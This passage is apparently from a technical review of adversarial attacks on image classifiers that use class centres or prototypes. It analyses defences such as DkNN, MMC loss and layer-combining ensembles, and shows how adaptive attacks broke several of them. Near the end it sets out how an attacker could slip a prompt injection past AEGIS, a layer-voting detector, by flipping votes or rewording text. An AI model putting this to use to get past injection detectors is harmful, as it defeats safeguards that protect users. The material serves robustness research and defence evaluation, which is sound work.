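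Wang uses the same idea to explain a weakness of distance rules. If $u$ is a natural difference between two images, a rule whose output barely changes with $u$ will also separate them poorly. As evidence, Wang cites DeepNCM, a 2018 network trained with an ordinary $\ell_2$ nearest-mean rule, which does worse as datasets get harder. A similar network in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) compares inputs with centres by inner product instead and, by Wang's account, matches a trained linear layer. DeepNCM's drop may be real, but relative sensitivity can't explain it, for the same reason as before. A more likely cause is that using class means restricts the weights. The centre fixes both the direction and the offset, whereas a trained head can adjust each to separate similar classes.

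### Replacing the head and nothing else

The first experiments use APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, to attack a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Wang concludes that simple distance rules are significantly more robust. This is a weak setting for the claim because strong white-box attacks can bring the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks close to zero. One rule's lead over another has little practical value when both are close to failing.

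Adversarially trained networks make a better test, and on them the plain swap raised robust accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on another. In a CIFAR-100 model by Cui and colleagues, Wang replaced the linear layer with an $\ell_2$ head, and accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss rose by 4.6 points. (CIFAR-100 has pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.) On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the same kind of swap on a model by Xu and colleagues lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 78.5% to 76.5%.

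Wang attributes the ImageNet result to the large number of classes, which would make the $\ell_2$ rule's limited power to discriminate matter more. The 4.6-point gain on CIFAR-100 comes from a single attack, which the swap may have weakened merely by changing the scale of the scores. When Wang used a wider set of attacks, a more elaborate head on the same CIFAR-100 model gained only 0.8 points. I suspect that part of the 4.6-point gain reflects a weakened attack rather than a more robust filter, but confirming this would require testing the plain head against the full set of attacks.

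### Stored and batch-computed centres

Wang's main proposal is a hybrid, which keeps the trained linear layer and adds a distance rule behind it. It works with two sets of centres. The first set is stored. During training, the hybrid updates each class's centre after every batch of images:

$$C_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow \lambda\, C_{\text{stored}} + (1-\lambda)\, C_{\text{labelled batch}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.98$, the CIFAR-10 setting, a batch loses half its influence after about 34 further batches. With 0.995, the setting for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this takes about 138 batches.

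The hybrid recomputes the second set of centres for every batch, including at test time. The linear layer labels each image in the batch, and the hybrid averages the feature vectors of images with the same label. A small trained linear layer, the mixer, then combines each class's stored and new centres into one. The final score for a class is the negative distance from the image's feature vector to this mixed centre.

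The classification of an image therefore depends on which other images are in the batch. It also depends on the linear layer more than one would expect from the description. Wang's formula puts a class's fresh centre at the origin if the linear layer assigned no image in the batch to that class. In a random batch of 64 ImageNet images, this applies to at least 936 of the thousand classes. Most of the other classes have a fresh centre computed from a single image, so the centre is that image's own feature vector, placed under the label that the linear layer had already chosen.

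Wang found that a version with only the fresh centres was not robust. It looked robust because choosing the top label is a hard step that blocks gradients, but an attacker could defeat it by attacking the linear layer alone. The rule also uses stored centres because the linear layer's mistakes cannot move them.

The dependence on the batch would be awkward for a content-safety filter. An operator who checks one picture at a time has a batch of one, while an operator who checks many together lets a user who uploads several pictures influence the centres that the filter uses to judge the other pictures in the batch.

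### The Mixed Surrogate Attack

A direct gradient attack on the hybrid is difficult for two reasons. The forward calculation uses hard labels, while the backward one substitutes the gradient of the softmax probabilities, so the gradient is for a slightly different function from the one under attack. The function also jumps when a small change flips a label, because an image then moves from one class's average to another's, and the gradient from the previous step is no longer useful.

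Athalye and colleagues' remedy for steps without usable gradients, called BPDA, keeps the real forward calculation and substitutes a smooth approximation on the way back. That deals with the first difficulty but leaves the jumps. Wang therefore built the Mixed Surrogate Attack, which runs APGD against two stand-in models and then tries the resulting images on the real hybrid:

- The first stand-in is the original network with its linear layer. Fooling it changes the labels and so disrupts the fresh centres.
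- The second is a soft version of the hybrid, which uses probabilities instead of hard labels in both directions but has the same stored centres and the same mixer.

Wang also runs the gradient-free Square Attack on the hybrid itself. The reported robust accuracy is the lowest that any of the attacks achieves.

This is a serious attempt at an adaptive attack, and a plain AutoAttack run would have been much less informative. However, APGD attacks the original models directly, with exact gradients, while the hybrid is tested on images made to fool closely related stand-in models, plus a random search that is usually weaker. If even a few images in a hundred fool the stand-in but not the hybrid, the hybrid will appear more robust by about as much as Wang reports.

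Taking the lowest accuracy is also more lenient than AutoAttack's own rule, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each succeed on 10% of the images, with no overlap, the lowest accuracy is 90%, but the network classifies only 80% of the images correctly under both. Attacks on different stand-ins are more likely to succeed on different images than two similar attacks on the same network, so the definition favours the hybrid if Wang applied it literally.

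### The gains and what they cost

Wang added the hybrid to adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, froze their weights and trained the new parts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the two CIFAR datasets before and after the change, at a limit of 8/255. Base models are listed by first author.

| Base model | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, robust |
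|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | 92.9 → 91.8 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 73.1 → 72.9 | 38.6 → 39.4 |
| Zekai Wang | 93.4 → 92.0 | 71.3 → 72.9 | 73.6 → 73.6 | 42.7 → 43.1 |
| Jia | 85.3 → 82.8 | 58.0 → 63.6 | 65.9 → 65.9 | 31.5 → 33.3 |
| Bartoldson | 93.7 → 91.9 | 74.1 → 76.4 | – | – |

Robust accuracy rose in every case, by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. Four ImageNet models gained 1.5 to 2.7 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. The one by Xu and colleagues rose from 58.3% to 60.6% and lost half a point on unaltered images.

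Wang took the hybrid apart on that last model, which helps to locate the gain:

| Head on the model by Xu and colleagues | Unaltered | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5 | 58.3 |
| Plain distance head | 76.5 | 55.1 |
| Distance and mixer | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| Distance and centre estimation | 78.2 | 58.8 |
| Full hybrid | 78.0 | 60.6 |
| Full hybrid, inner product instead of distance | 73.1 | 55.3 |

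On ImageNet, using distance alone worsens the result, and adding one of the two other components roughly restores the original figure. Only all three together give a clear improvement. The ImageNet evidence therefore supports the full combination and counts against changing only the decision rule.

The last row is the closest to a controlled comparison of distance with inner product, and the distance rule scores 5.3 points higher. But for given centres, the two versions choose different labels only because the distance rule also subtracts the offset $\tfrac12\|\mu_k\|^2$. The inner-product version also lost 5.4 points on unaltered images, so its head was probably a poor fit for this design or its training settings, and its low robust accuracy is weak evidence about linear heads in general.

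### Could something else explain the gains?

Sampling error is the easiest candidate to check. Wang used a quarter of each CIFAR test set, which is 2,500 images. For Zekai Wang's CIFAR-10 model, the standard error of the difference between 71.3% and 72.9%, treated as if the two figures came from separate samples, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.713\times0.287}{2500}+\frac{0.729\times0.271}{2500}} \approx 0.013$$

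or about 1.3 points. The gain of 1.6 points is only 1.3 standard errors, well within what chance could produce. The gain of 5.6 points on Jia's model is about four standard errors, and the 2.3 points on ImageNet, where Wang tested 5,000 images, are a little over two.

This calculation is too pessimistic because both heads saw the same images, so the uncertainty in the gain depends on how often exactly one of them was right. A gain of 1.6 points is a net 40 images. If the hybrid was right on 50 images where the original was wrong, and wrong on 10 where the original was right, the standard error is only 0.3 points and the gain is clear. If the numbers were 240 and 200, the standard error would be 0.8 points and the gain borderline. By the usual test (McNemar's), the gain is significant at the 5% level if exactly one head was right on fewer than about 415 images. That seems likely for two heads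 on one encoder, but checking it requires per-image results. For the smallest CIFAR-100 gain, 0.4 points or 10 images, the limit is about 26 images, which is much harder to meet.

Wang also used a weaker attack than RobustBench does, cutting APGD from 100 steps to 40 and leaving out FAB, which Wang judged much less effective and no threat to these models. Wang estimates that this raises all figures about half a point above the leaderboard's. That fits Bartoldson's model, which scored 74.1% in Wang's tests and 73.71% on RobustBench. On CIFAR-100, however, Cui's model scored 38.6%, below its 39.18% on RobustBench. A weaker attack cannot lower robust accuracy, so the quarter of the test set that Wang sampled was probably somewhat harder than the full set.

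Fine-tuning is a more serious confounder. Wang trained the hybrid on adversarial inputs for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and two on the other datasets, using a loss function developed by Cui and colleagues. The original heads did not get this extra training. Jia's model, which comes from an older training method, gained 5.6 points, while Cui's own model gained about 2. We would expect this pattern if the newer loss caused part of the gain, but four models are too few to establish that. Wang acknowledges that the fine-tuning may differ a lot from the original training and that good settings are hard to determine. The comparison lacks a simple control, which is the original linear layer fine-tuned with the same loss for the same number of epochs.

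The gains from a previous add-on of this type, MeanSparse, disappeared under a better attack. MeanSparse is an operator inserted into an already trained network to suppress small variations of the features around their mean. Added to Bartoldson's model, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, the figure that puts it first in Bunzel's comparison. But RobustBench also lists a result for APGD with BPDA, which lowers it to 73.10%, below the model without the add-on. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the base model at 42.67% and the MeanSparse version at 44.78% under AutoAttack, but at 42.25% under BPDA. Most of Wang's gains are about as large as the ones MeanSparse lost, one and a half to two points. Wang did test the hybrid with BPDA and more, and its gains held up, but the hybrid is also harder to attack properly, and no independent group seems to have tried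 yet.

### Other comparisons on a fixed encoder

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) make the closest independent comparison in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They trained small image networks with a softmax head, froze the encoder, and fitted two more heads to the same features. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses the boundary with the widest gap to the training examples. The other was a prototype head called GLVQ, which learns one centre per class instead of using the class mean. Each centre starts as a random training image, and training changes its pixels. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. None of the networks had adversarial training.

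The prototype head was mostly harder to fool than the two linear heads. It was the most robust on all three datasets under FGSM, an attack that takes a single large gradient step. Khan and colleagues report that it was also more robust under PGD and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that flips the label. On MNIST, the average length of that change was 1.57 for the prototype head and 0.91 for each linear head. The prototype head lost less than two points of ordinary accuracy.

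A linear layer with softmax has an exact margin in feature space, so their explanation that only the nearest-prototype rule has a margin can't be right as stated. With one prototype per class, the GLVQ head is itself a linear head, and all three heads draw flat boundaries through the same features. The experiment shows that prototype training found better-placed boundaries. It would be interesting to know whether copying those boundaries into an ordinary linear layer, and attacking both versions with the same loss, gives the same figures.

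That last condition matters because Khan and colleagues attacked the linear heads through the cross-entropy loss and the prototype head through its own training loss. In an early experiment, they had mistakenly included an extra training penalty in the loss under attack, and the network looked much more robust than it was. Each attack, including PGD, used a single random start, and they did not run AutoAttack. The prototype head's advantage is largest under FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks, and smaller under PGD and Carlini–Wagner. One would expect this pattern if the weaker attacks partly failed on the prototype head because of their own limitations, but a real, small advantage could also produce it.

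Some of the differences between the heads are no larger than the variation between runs. On Imagenette, the linear head's average Carlini–Wagner change was 0.36 in one run and 0.46 in another. The prototype head's average was 0.387, between the two.

In the same study, Khan and colleagues also altered the encoder by adding a little random noise to each image during training and penalising the encoder if its features moved too far in response. On MNIST this raised the average Carlini–Wagner change from 0.91 to 1.79 for the linear heads and from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head. Altering the encoder nearly doubled the change, while switching heads multiplied it by about 1.7. Under PGD at a limit of 0.2 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), accuracy was nearly zero for every head on the ordinary encoder but about 53% for the prototype head on the altered one. On CIFAR-10 the prototype head's Carlini–Wagner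 result was 0.194 with either encoder. Khan and colleagues regard the head as the dominant factor overall, which fits the CIFAR-10 results but not the MNIST ones.

Work on diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, shows that robust accuracy measured on a frozen encoder can fall sharply under a different attack. Yagoda and colleagues (2025) trained a classification head on a frozen diffusion encoder, added random noise at test time, and reported 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that a simple attack that averages gradients over many random draws of the noise could reduce this to 17.3%. It also tested a linear head on a diffusion encoder with fixed noise and found that the features still needed robust training to compete with adversarially trained networks.

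## Do class centres from earlier layers resist attack better?

An encoder computes its feature vector in a series of steps called layers, and an engineer can apply a nearest-centre rule to the output of any of them. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the output of layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and let the centre $\mu_k^{(\ell)}$ be the average of $f_\ell$ over the training examples of class $k$. The rule picks the class whose centre is closest to $f_\ell(x)$.

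The rule requires no retraining and doesn't use any layer after $\ell$. At an earlier layer it is a different classifier from the softmax head, but at the last layer of a network that has undergone neural collapse, it gives the same labels as the head, so it can't add any robustness.

Su and colleagues tested such rules layer by layer. They trained two image networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. They trained for 400 epochs, long enough for collapse to occur. The main attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a total limit of 8/255.

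### Where attacked images land

PGD reduced the accuracy of the normally trained networks to zero. Random noise of a similar size barely disturbed the feature clusters, so the damage came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the wrong label the network gave them. Measured from the overall mean, each group's average feature vector pointed in almost the same direction as the centre of the wrong class, though its length varied. This alignment was not guaranteed, because the attack's loss only rewards moving away from the correct class. Attacks that targeted a specified wrong class for each correct class succeeded on every image and changed the features in much the same way.

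A nearest-centre rule on the last layer will therefore usually make the same mistake as the softmax head. The length of an attacked feature doesn't change which centre is nearest, because the centres all have the same length under collapse.

In adversarially trained networks, however, the features of both unaltered and attacked training images collapsed, and their centres coincided. The attacked features were more spread out, but a nearest-centre rule still labelled them correctly. The pattern did not hold for attacked test images, of which these networks labelled fewer than 40% correctly.

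TRADES, another robust training method, produced no such collapse. It trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the network's probabilities for an image differ from those for its attacked copy. The resulting networks were robust, but Su and colleagues' collapse measures, on which larger values mean less collapse, were roughly ten times as large as after adversarial training. So tight clusters aren't necessary for robustness, and the normally trained networks show that they aren't sufficient either.

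### The 40% result

Surprisingly, class centres from the early layers of the normally trained networks labelled about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly in both the training and test sets, while the full network got essentially all of them wrong. Guessing would get 10% right. Centres from the early layers of adversarially trained networks did worse, but Su and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable because each network faced attacks built against it.

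Some of this apparent robustness may reflect a weak classifier that the attack did not affect. Su and colleagues conclude that attacked and unaltered images are indistinguishable in the early layers. If so, the early-layer rule should also get only about 40% of *unaltered* images right.

A bigger problem is that the attacks targeted the softmax output of the whole network. For the early-layer rule they are transfer attacks, and an attack aimed at the rule itself could do far more damage. A rough calculation shows how much more. Let $g$ be the gradient of the early-layer rule's score gap with respect to the pixels. As in the margin estimate for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, an attack aimed at the rule changes the gap by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Shifting the pixel values with signs unrelated to $g$ typically changes it by only $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If the 3,072 gradient values of a CIFAR-10 image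 follow a normal distribution, the ratio is

$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3072}{\pi}} \approx 44$$

Real transfer attacks work better than perturbations with unrelated signs because the full network's gradient passes through the same early layers, but there is a wide range between the two extremes.

The missing test is easy to run. The attacker would use PGD to maximise

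$$L = \big\|f_\ell(x')-\mu_y^{(\ell)}\big\|^2 - \min_{k\ne y}\big\|f_\ell(x')-\mu_k^{(\ell)}\big\|^2$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The rule mislabels $x'$ once $L$ is positive. The gradient passes through fewer layers than in the original attack, so the test should also be cheaper. Su and colleagues did not report one, so 40% is only an upper bound on the rule's robust accuracy.

### A defence built from middle-layer centres

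Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, built a two-stage defence on a similar observation. They compute class centres after each block of a normally trained network and compare them with an image's features by cosine similarity. If no class matches well enough across the layers, the defence flags the image as attacked. It then relabels flagged images by a vote among the centre rules of three middle layers and keeps the network's own label for the rest.

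The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with attacks at 8/255:

| Method | ResNet-20, unaltered | ResNet-20, attacked | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 92.03 | 4.91 | 92.24 | 4.9 |
| Middle-layer centres | 82.77 | 44.17 | 80.01 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial training | 77.64 | 52.94 | 78.48 | 50.74 |

Sun and colleagues present this as robustness inherent in ordinary networks, but they too aimed the attack at the network's own output. They also chose the detection threshold and the three layers using attacked images, apparently the same test images they used for the final figures. The attack may not have been very strong either, since it left undefended networks with about 5% accuracy, while Su and colleagues' ten-step PGD left them with essentially none.

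An attacker who knows the defence can raise the image's similarity to a wrong class until the detector no longer flags it, which leaves the network's wrong label in place. The attacker can also let the detector flag the image and fool the middle-layer vote instead. Until someone tests both attacks, the 44–46% doesn't show that middle-layer centres come close to adversarial training in robustness.

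### Deep k-nearest neighbours

An older defence that uses every layer has faced a proper adaptive attack. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the softmax decision with a search for similar training examples. At each layer $\lambda$, their method (DkNN) finds the 75 training images whose features are most similar to those of the input $x$. It is a relative of the nearest-centre rule in which every training example acts as its own centre. For each possible label $j$, DkNN counts the neighbours that disagree:

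$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \#\{\text{neighbours at layer } \lambda \text{ with a label other than } j\}$$

It then compares this count with the counts for a set of held-out images and their true labels. The share of held-out images with a count at least as high is the label's support. It predicts the label with the most support, and this support is called the prediction's credibility. For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 60 of them disagree with the predicted label, and 15 of 750 held-out images had 60 or more disagreements, the credibility is 2%.

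Papernot and McDaniel first used attacks built against the plain network. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). BIM is essentially PGD without a random start. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the plain network and then for DkNN:

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1 → 54.9 | 0.7 → 16.8 | 0.7 → 94.4 |
| SVHN | 9.3 → 28.6 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 4.7 → 80.5 |
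| GTSRB | 12.3 → 22.3 | 6.5 → 13.6 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

DkNN looks excellent against Carlini–Wagner but poor against BIM. A likely reason is that Carlini–Wagner is designed to find the smallest change that flips the network's final label, which leaves most neighbours in the earlier layers unchanged. BIM keeps altering the input after the label has flipped, and this was usually enough to fool DkNN too, even though BIM was aimed at a different classifier.

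Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which changes an image until its first-layer features resemble those of a particular image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes limited to 0.3 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes limited to 0.1. They note that the successful images often looked ambiguous to people, or like the wrong digit.

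This attack is stricter than it needs to be. The attacker doesn't have to imitate one image, only to collect enough neighbours from the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built an attack around that goal. It selects a group of training images $x_i$ from a wrong class and pulls the input towards them at all layers together:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i \sum_{\lambda} \sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|-\eta_\lambda\big)$$

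Whether a training image is among the 75 nearest is a yes-or-no condition, which has no useful gradient. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ replaces it with a smooth step from 0 to 1. The step is centred on $\eta_\lambda$, the typical distance to the 75th neighbour, so the attack gains little by reducing its distance to images that are already close enough.

On MNIST, DkNN labelled 98.83% of unaltered images correctly. With perturbations limited to 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 88.91%, while the new attack reduced it to 17.44%. At a limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The classifier and the limits were the same, so the difference came entirely from the attack's design.

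Rejecting predictions with credibility below 0.1 blocked most of the successful adversarial images, but 28% still got through at a limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 91.15%, which is low for MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise credibility, so an attack designed to do so might get more images through.

The same experiments contain some evidence in favour of early layers. Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked a nearest-neighbour rule on the raw pixels, which amounts to using layer zero. At the 0.2 limit, their gradient attack reduced its accuracy from 95.74% to 85.14%. Under the $\ell_2$ version, successful changes had an average length of 6.57 for the pixel rule and 2.16 for DkNN. This fits Papernot and McDaniel's view that a network's layers gradually magnify small changes to the input. However, the attack was heuristic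 and may have worked less well on the pixel rule, and comparing raw pixels is much easier for MNIST digits than for photographs. Early layers may well be harder to manipulate, but the 40% on CIFAR-10 suggests they contain much less of the information needed to tell classes apart.

### Later defences that combine layers

The closest adaptive test on CIFAR images is of a defence that uses trained linear heads instead of centres. Much like Su and colleagues, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) observed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the intermediate features still look mostly like a dog's. They put a linear head on each of several layers and combined the scores with CrossMax, which normalises them and takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class. This stops one fooled layer from deciding the outcome. The network also received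 noisy copies of each image at several resolutions. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that CrossMax and the random noise in the defence were masking gradients. The researchers trained the defence with its official code, and their models reached 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. They then built adversarial images against a copy that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, averaged the gradients over many draws of the noise, and tried the images on the real defence. With further tuning, robust accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they are uncertain by a few points, but the fall is far too large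 to be chance. They are corrected figures, because a bug in the first version of the evaluation had allowed changes well beyond the limit.

A centre rule on one early layer has neither noise nor CrossMax, so a gradient attack on it should be more straightforward. But Zhang and colleagues attacked a combination that included several layers, so their result doesn't show how much accuracy an early layer would keep on its own.

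Developers of text filters have also begun to combine layers. The moderation filter by Chrabąszcz and colleagues uses class centres from several layers of a language model. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes AEGIS, a detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a chatbot reads). AEGIS flags an input when at least $\Gamma$ layers vote to flag it. The paper calculates how far the features must move to flip each layer's vote and proves that a harmless input stays unflagged if the change is smaller than the $\Gamma$-th smallest of these distances. If three layers have distances of 1, 2 and 5, and flagging takes two votes, the guarantee covers changes smaller than 2.

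That guarantee protects against false alarms, whereas an attacker usually wants the detector to miss something. To hide an injection that all $n$ layers flag, the attacker must flip $n-\Gamma+1$ votes, but if only $\Gamma$ layers flag it, flipping one is enough. The distance also applies to the model's internal features, not the text. Rewording a few phrases can change the features at every layer, and the proof doesn't limit the size of that change.

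## Do networks trained around class centres withstand adaptive attacks?

An engineer can choose class centres before training, rather than adding them to a finished network, and train the encoder to gather each class's features around its own centre. This changes the whole network, so it could plausibly improve robustness more than a new decision rule on an existing encoder. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a well-known method of this kind, the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, and reported about 25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to below 0.5% with an adaptive attack.

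### Fixed centres and dense features

The MMC loss is half the squared distance between an example's feature vector and the centre of its class:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac12\,\|h-\mu_y\|^2$$

MMC's class centres stay fixed during training. In an older method, the centre loss, they follow the features, so the loss would reach zero if all features and centres shrank to the origin. The centre loss therefore needs an ordinary softmax loss alongside it, while MMC doesn't.

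Pang and colleagues give every centre a length of 10 and make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Two centres then lie at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. This is the same equal spacing that neural collapse produces. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centres is

$$2\cdot 10^2\,\big(1+\tfrac19\big) \approx 222$$

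so they are about 14.9 apart, and a feature vector exactly on its centre has a margin of about 7.45. The trained network picks the nearest centre. Since all centres are equally long, this is a linear head without biases, and any robustness has to come from the encoder.

The argument for the loss starts from a theoretical result that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. New images are expensive, so Pang and colleagues try to pack the features of the existing ones more densely, in the hope that each input will have enough neighbours for robust learning. They derive the density of training examples around a feature vector with loss $C$:

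$$\text{density} \propto \frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of training examples in the class, $p_k(C)$ describes how common a loss of $C$ is among them, and $d$ is the number of features. The density grows rapidly as the loss approaches zero. (The exponent should be $(d-2)/2$, because the thickness of a shell of given loss also depends on its radius, but this hardly matters when $d$ is large.) A softmax loss depends only on differences between scores and can keep falling as the features move outwards, so it doesn't keep them close together.

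However, density in feature space is a poor guide to robustness. Dividing all features and centres by 10 multiplies the density by $10^d$, where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, but leaves every predicted label unchanged for both unaltered and attacked images. Packing the features closer together also adds no new training images, and a loss computed only on unaltered images does little to limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the features.

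### The original results

The table shows some of Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, under 50-step PGD. A targeted attack is meant to make the network predict one particular wrong class, and an untargeted attack any wrong class.

| Training | Unaltered | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9 | ≤ 1 | 3.6 | ≤ 1 | 2.6 |
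| Fixed centres, softmax loss | 92.4 | ≤ 1 | 9.7 | ≤ 1 | 5.5 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| MMC | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 17.5 |

The improvement came with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy and little extra computation. On CIFAR-100, MMC kept 21.9% accuracy under the untargeted attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, against 7.4% for softmax. Pang and colleagues claim a larger gain on CIFAR-100 than an earlier defence by Mustafa and colleagues, whose prototype conformity loss also pulls features towards class prototypes.

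Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks to the loss. Untargeted PGD maximised the distance to the correct centre, and targeted PGD minimised the distance to a chosen wrong one. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from many queries instead of computing them. Accuracy under SPSA was 57% with 128 queries per estimate and 37% with 8,192, so SPSA was never stronger than 50-step PGD. They took this as evidence against gradient masking.

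Some of the figures should have raised doubts. At 16/255, accuracy was 13.4% under the targeted attack and 17.5% under the untargeted one. Any success for a targeted attack is also a success for an untargeted one, so the untargeted attack must have missed images it could have broken. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which used a better loss, needed an average $\ell_2$ change of only 0.17 to flip the label of an MMC network. That was more than the 0.07 for softmax, but far below the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and about a tenth of the largest $\ell_2$ change possible at 8/255. An $\ell_2$ attack may exceed the $\ell_\infty$ limit by concentrating its change on a few pixels, but an average this small makes 25% robust accuracy at 8/255 hard to believe.

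The untargeted loss is flawed because moving features away from one centre need not bring them closer to another. In the two-feature filter with centres at (0,0) and (4,0), an attack could push a feature vector from the first centre to (−10,0). The loss would rise from 0 to 50, but the label would never change. The gradient of this loss is also proportional to $h-\mu_y$. For an image that the network fits well, this vector is short and its direction gives little information about where the nearest boundary lies. SPSA is gradient-free, so it can get around bad gradients, but it used the same loss as PGD and couldn't reveal that the loss itself was flawed.

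### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the network's scores, which are negative distances to the centres. The top score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, very different from an ordinary classifier's scores. They recognised the pattern from defensive distillation, an earlier defence that attackers had beaten by dividing the scores by a large constant. Here, the same division reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

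They then dropped softmax and cross-entropy from the attack and minimised the squared distance to a wrong centre directly:

$$L_t(x') = \|h(x')-\mu_t\|^2$$

The attack ran once for each wrong class, and an image counted as robust only if every run failed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included no adaptive attacks, but by Pang and colleagues' description, their targeted attack minimised half of $L_t$, which is the same objective. The number of targets could explain much of the gap. Pang and colleagues describe targeted attacks with a single target label, and a class that is hard to reach from one image may be easy to reach from another. If each run succeeded on 73% of images, independently of the others, nine runs would together succeed on practically all of them. Real runs are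 not independent, and the two groups may also have used different step sizes or numbers of restarts, so the exact cause is uncertain.

### Why the gradient vanished

The scores explain why cross-entropy failed. For scores $s_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the correct class has a score of 0 and the nine others have −200, each wrong class has a probability of about

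$$e^{-200} \approx 1.4\times10^{-87}$$

The smallest positive number in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. The computer therefore rounds the nine wrong probabilities to zero and the correct one to exactly 1, which makes all ten parts of the gradient zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full step, but the sign of zero is zero and the image does not change.

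Dividing the scores by 100 changes −200 to −2. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 6%, and the gradient returns.

The spacing of the centres would produce scores of this size if the distances are squared. Tramèr and colleagues write the scores as plain distances, which would put the wrong classes' scores near −15. The resulting probabilities, about $e^{-15}$ or 0.0000003, would not round to zero. Squared distances give about −222 for a feature vector on its own class's centre, which fits what they saw. The problem would be worse in a two-class filter with centres of length 10, because the centres would lie 20 apart and the wrong class would score −400.

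Rescaling may have helped so little because the cross-entropy gradient doesn't point towards a single wrong class. Near the correct centre, the nine wrong classes have almost equal probabilities, so the gradient pulls the features towards the average of their centres. The ten centres sum to zero, so this average is $-\mu_y/9$, just beyond the origin. An attack that followed this direction would have to move the features by 10 to reach the origin, where all classes tie. Moving straight towards one wrong centre would cross the boundary after 7.45. An actual attack soon departs from this symmetrical path, but the calculation shows why one targeted run per wrong class can do better than a single untargeted run.

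### Error-correcting codes

Tramèr and colleagues note that MMC resembles a 2019 defence by Verma and Swami, which also compares a network's output with fixed target points. Their defence gives each class a codeword, such as 0011 or 0101, and trains a separate classifier for each digit. The nearest codeword decides the label, so outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 mean 0011. This is meant to leave enough correct digits to recover the class even if an attack fools a few of the classifiers.

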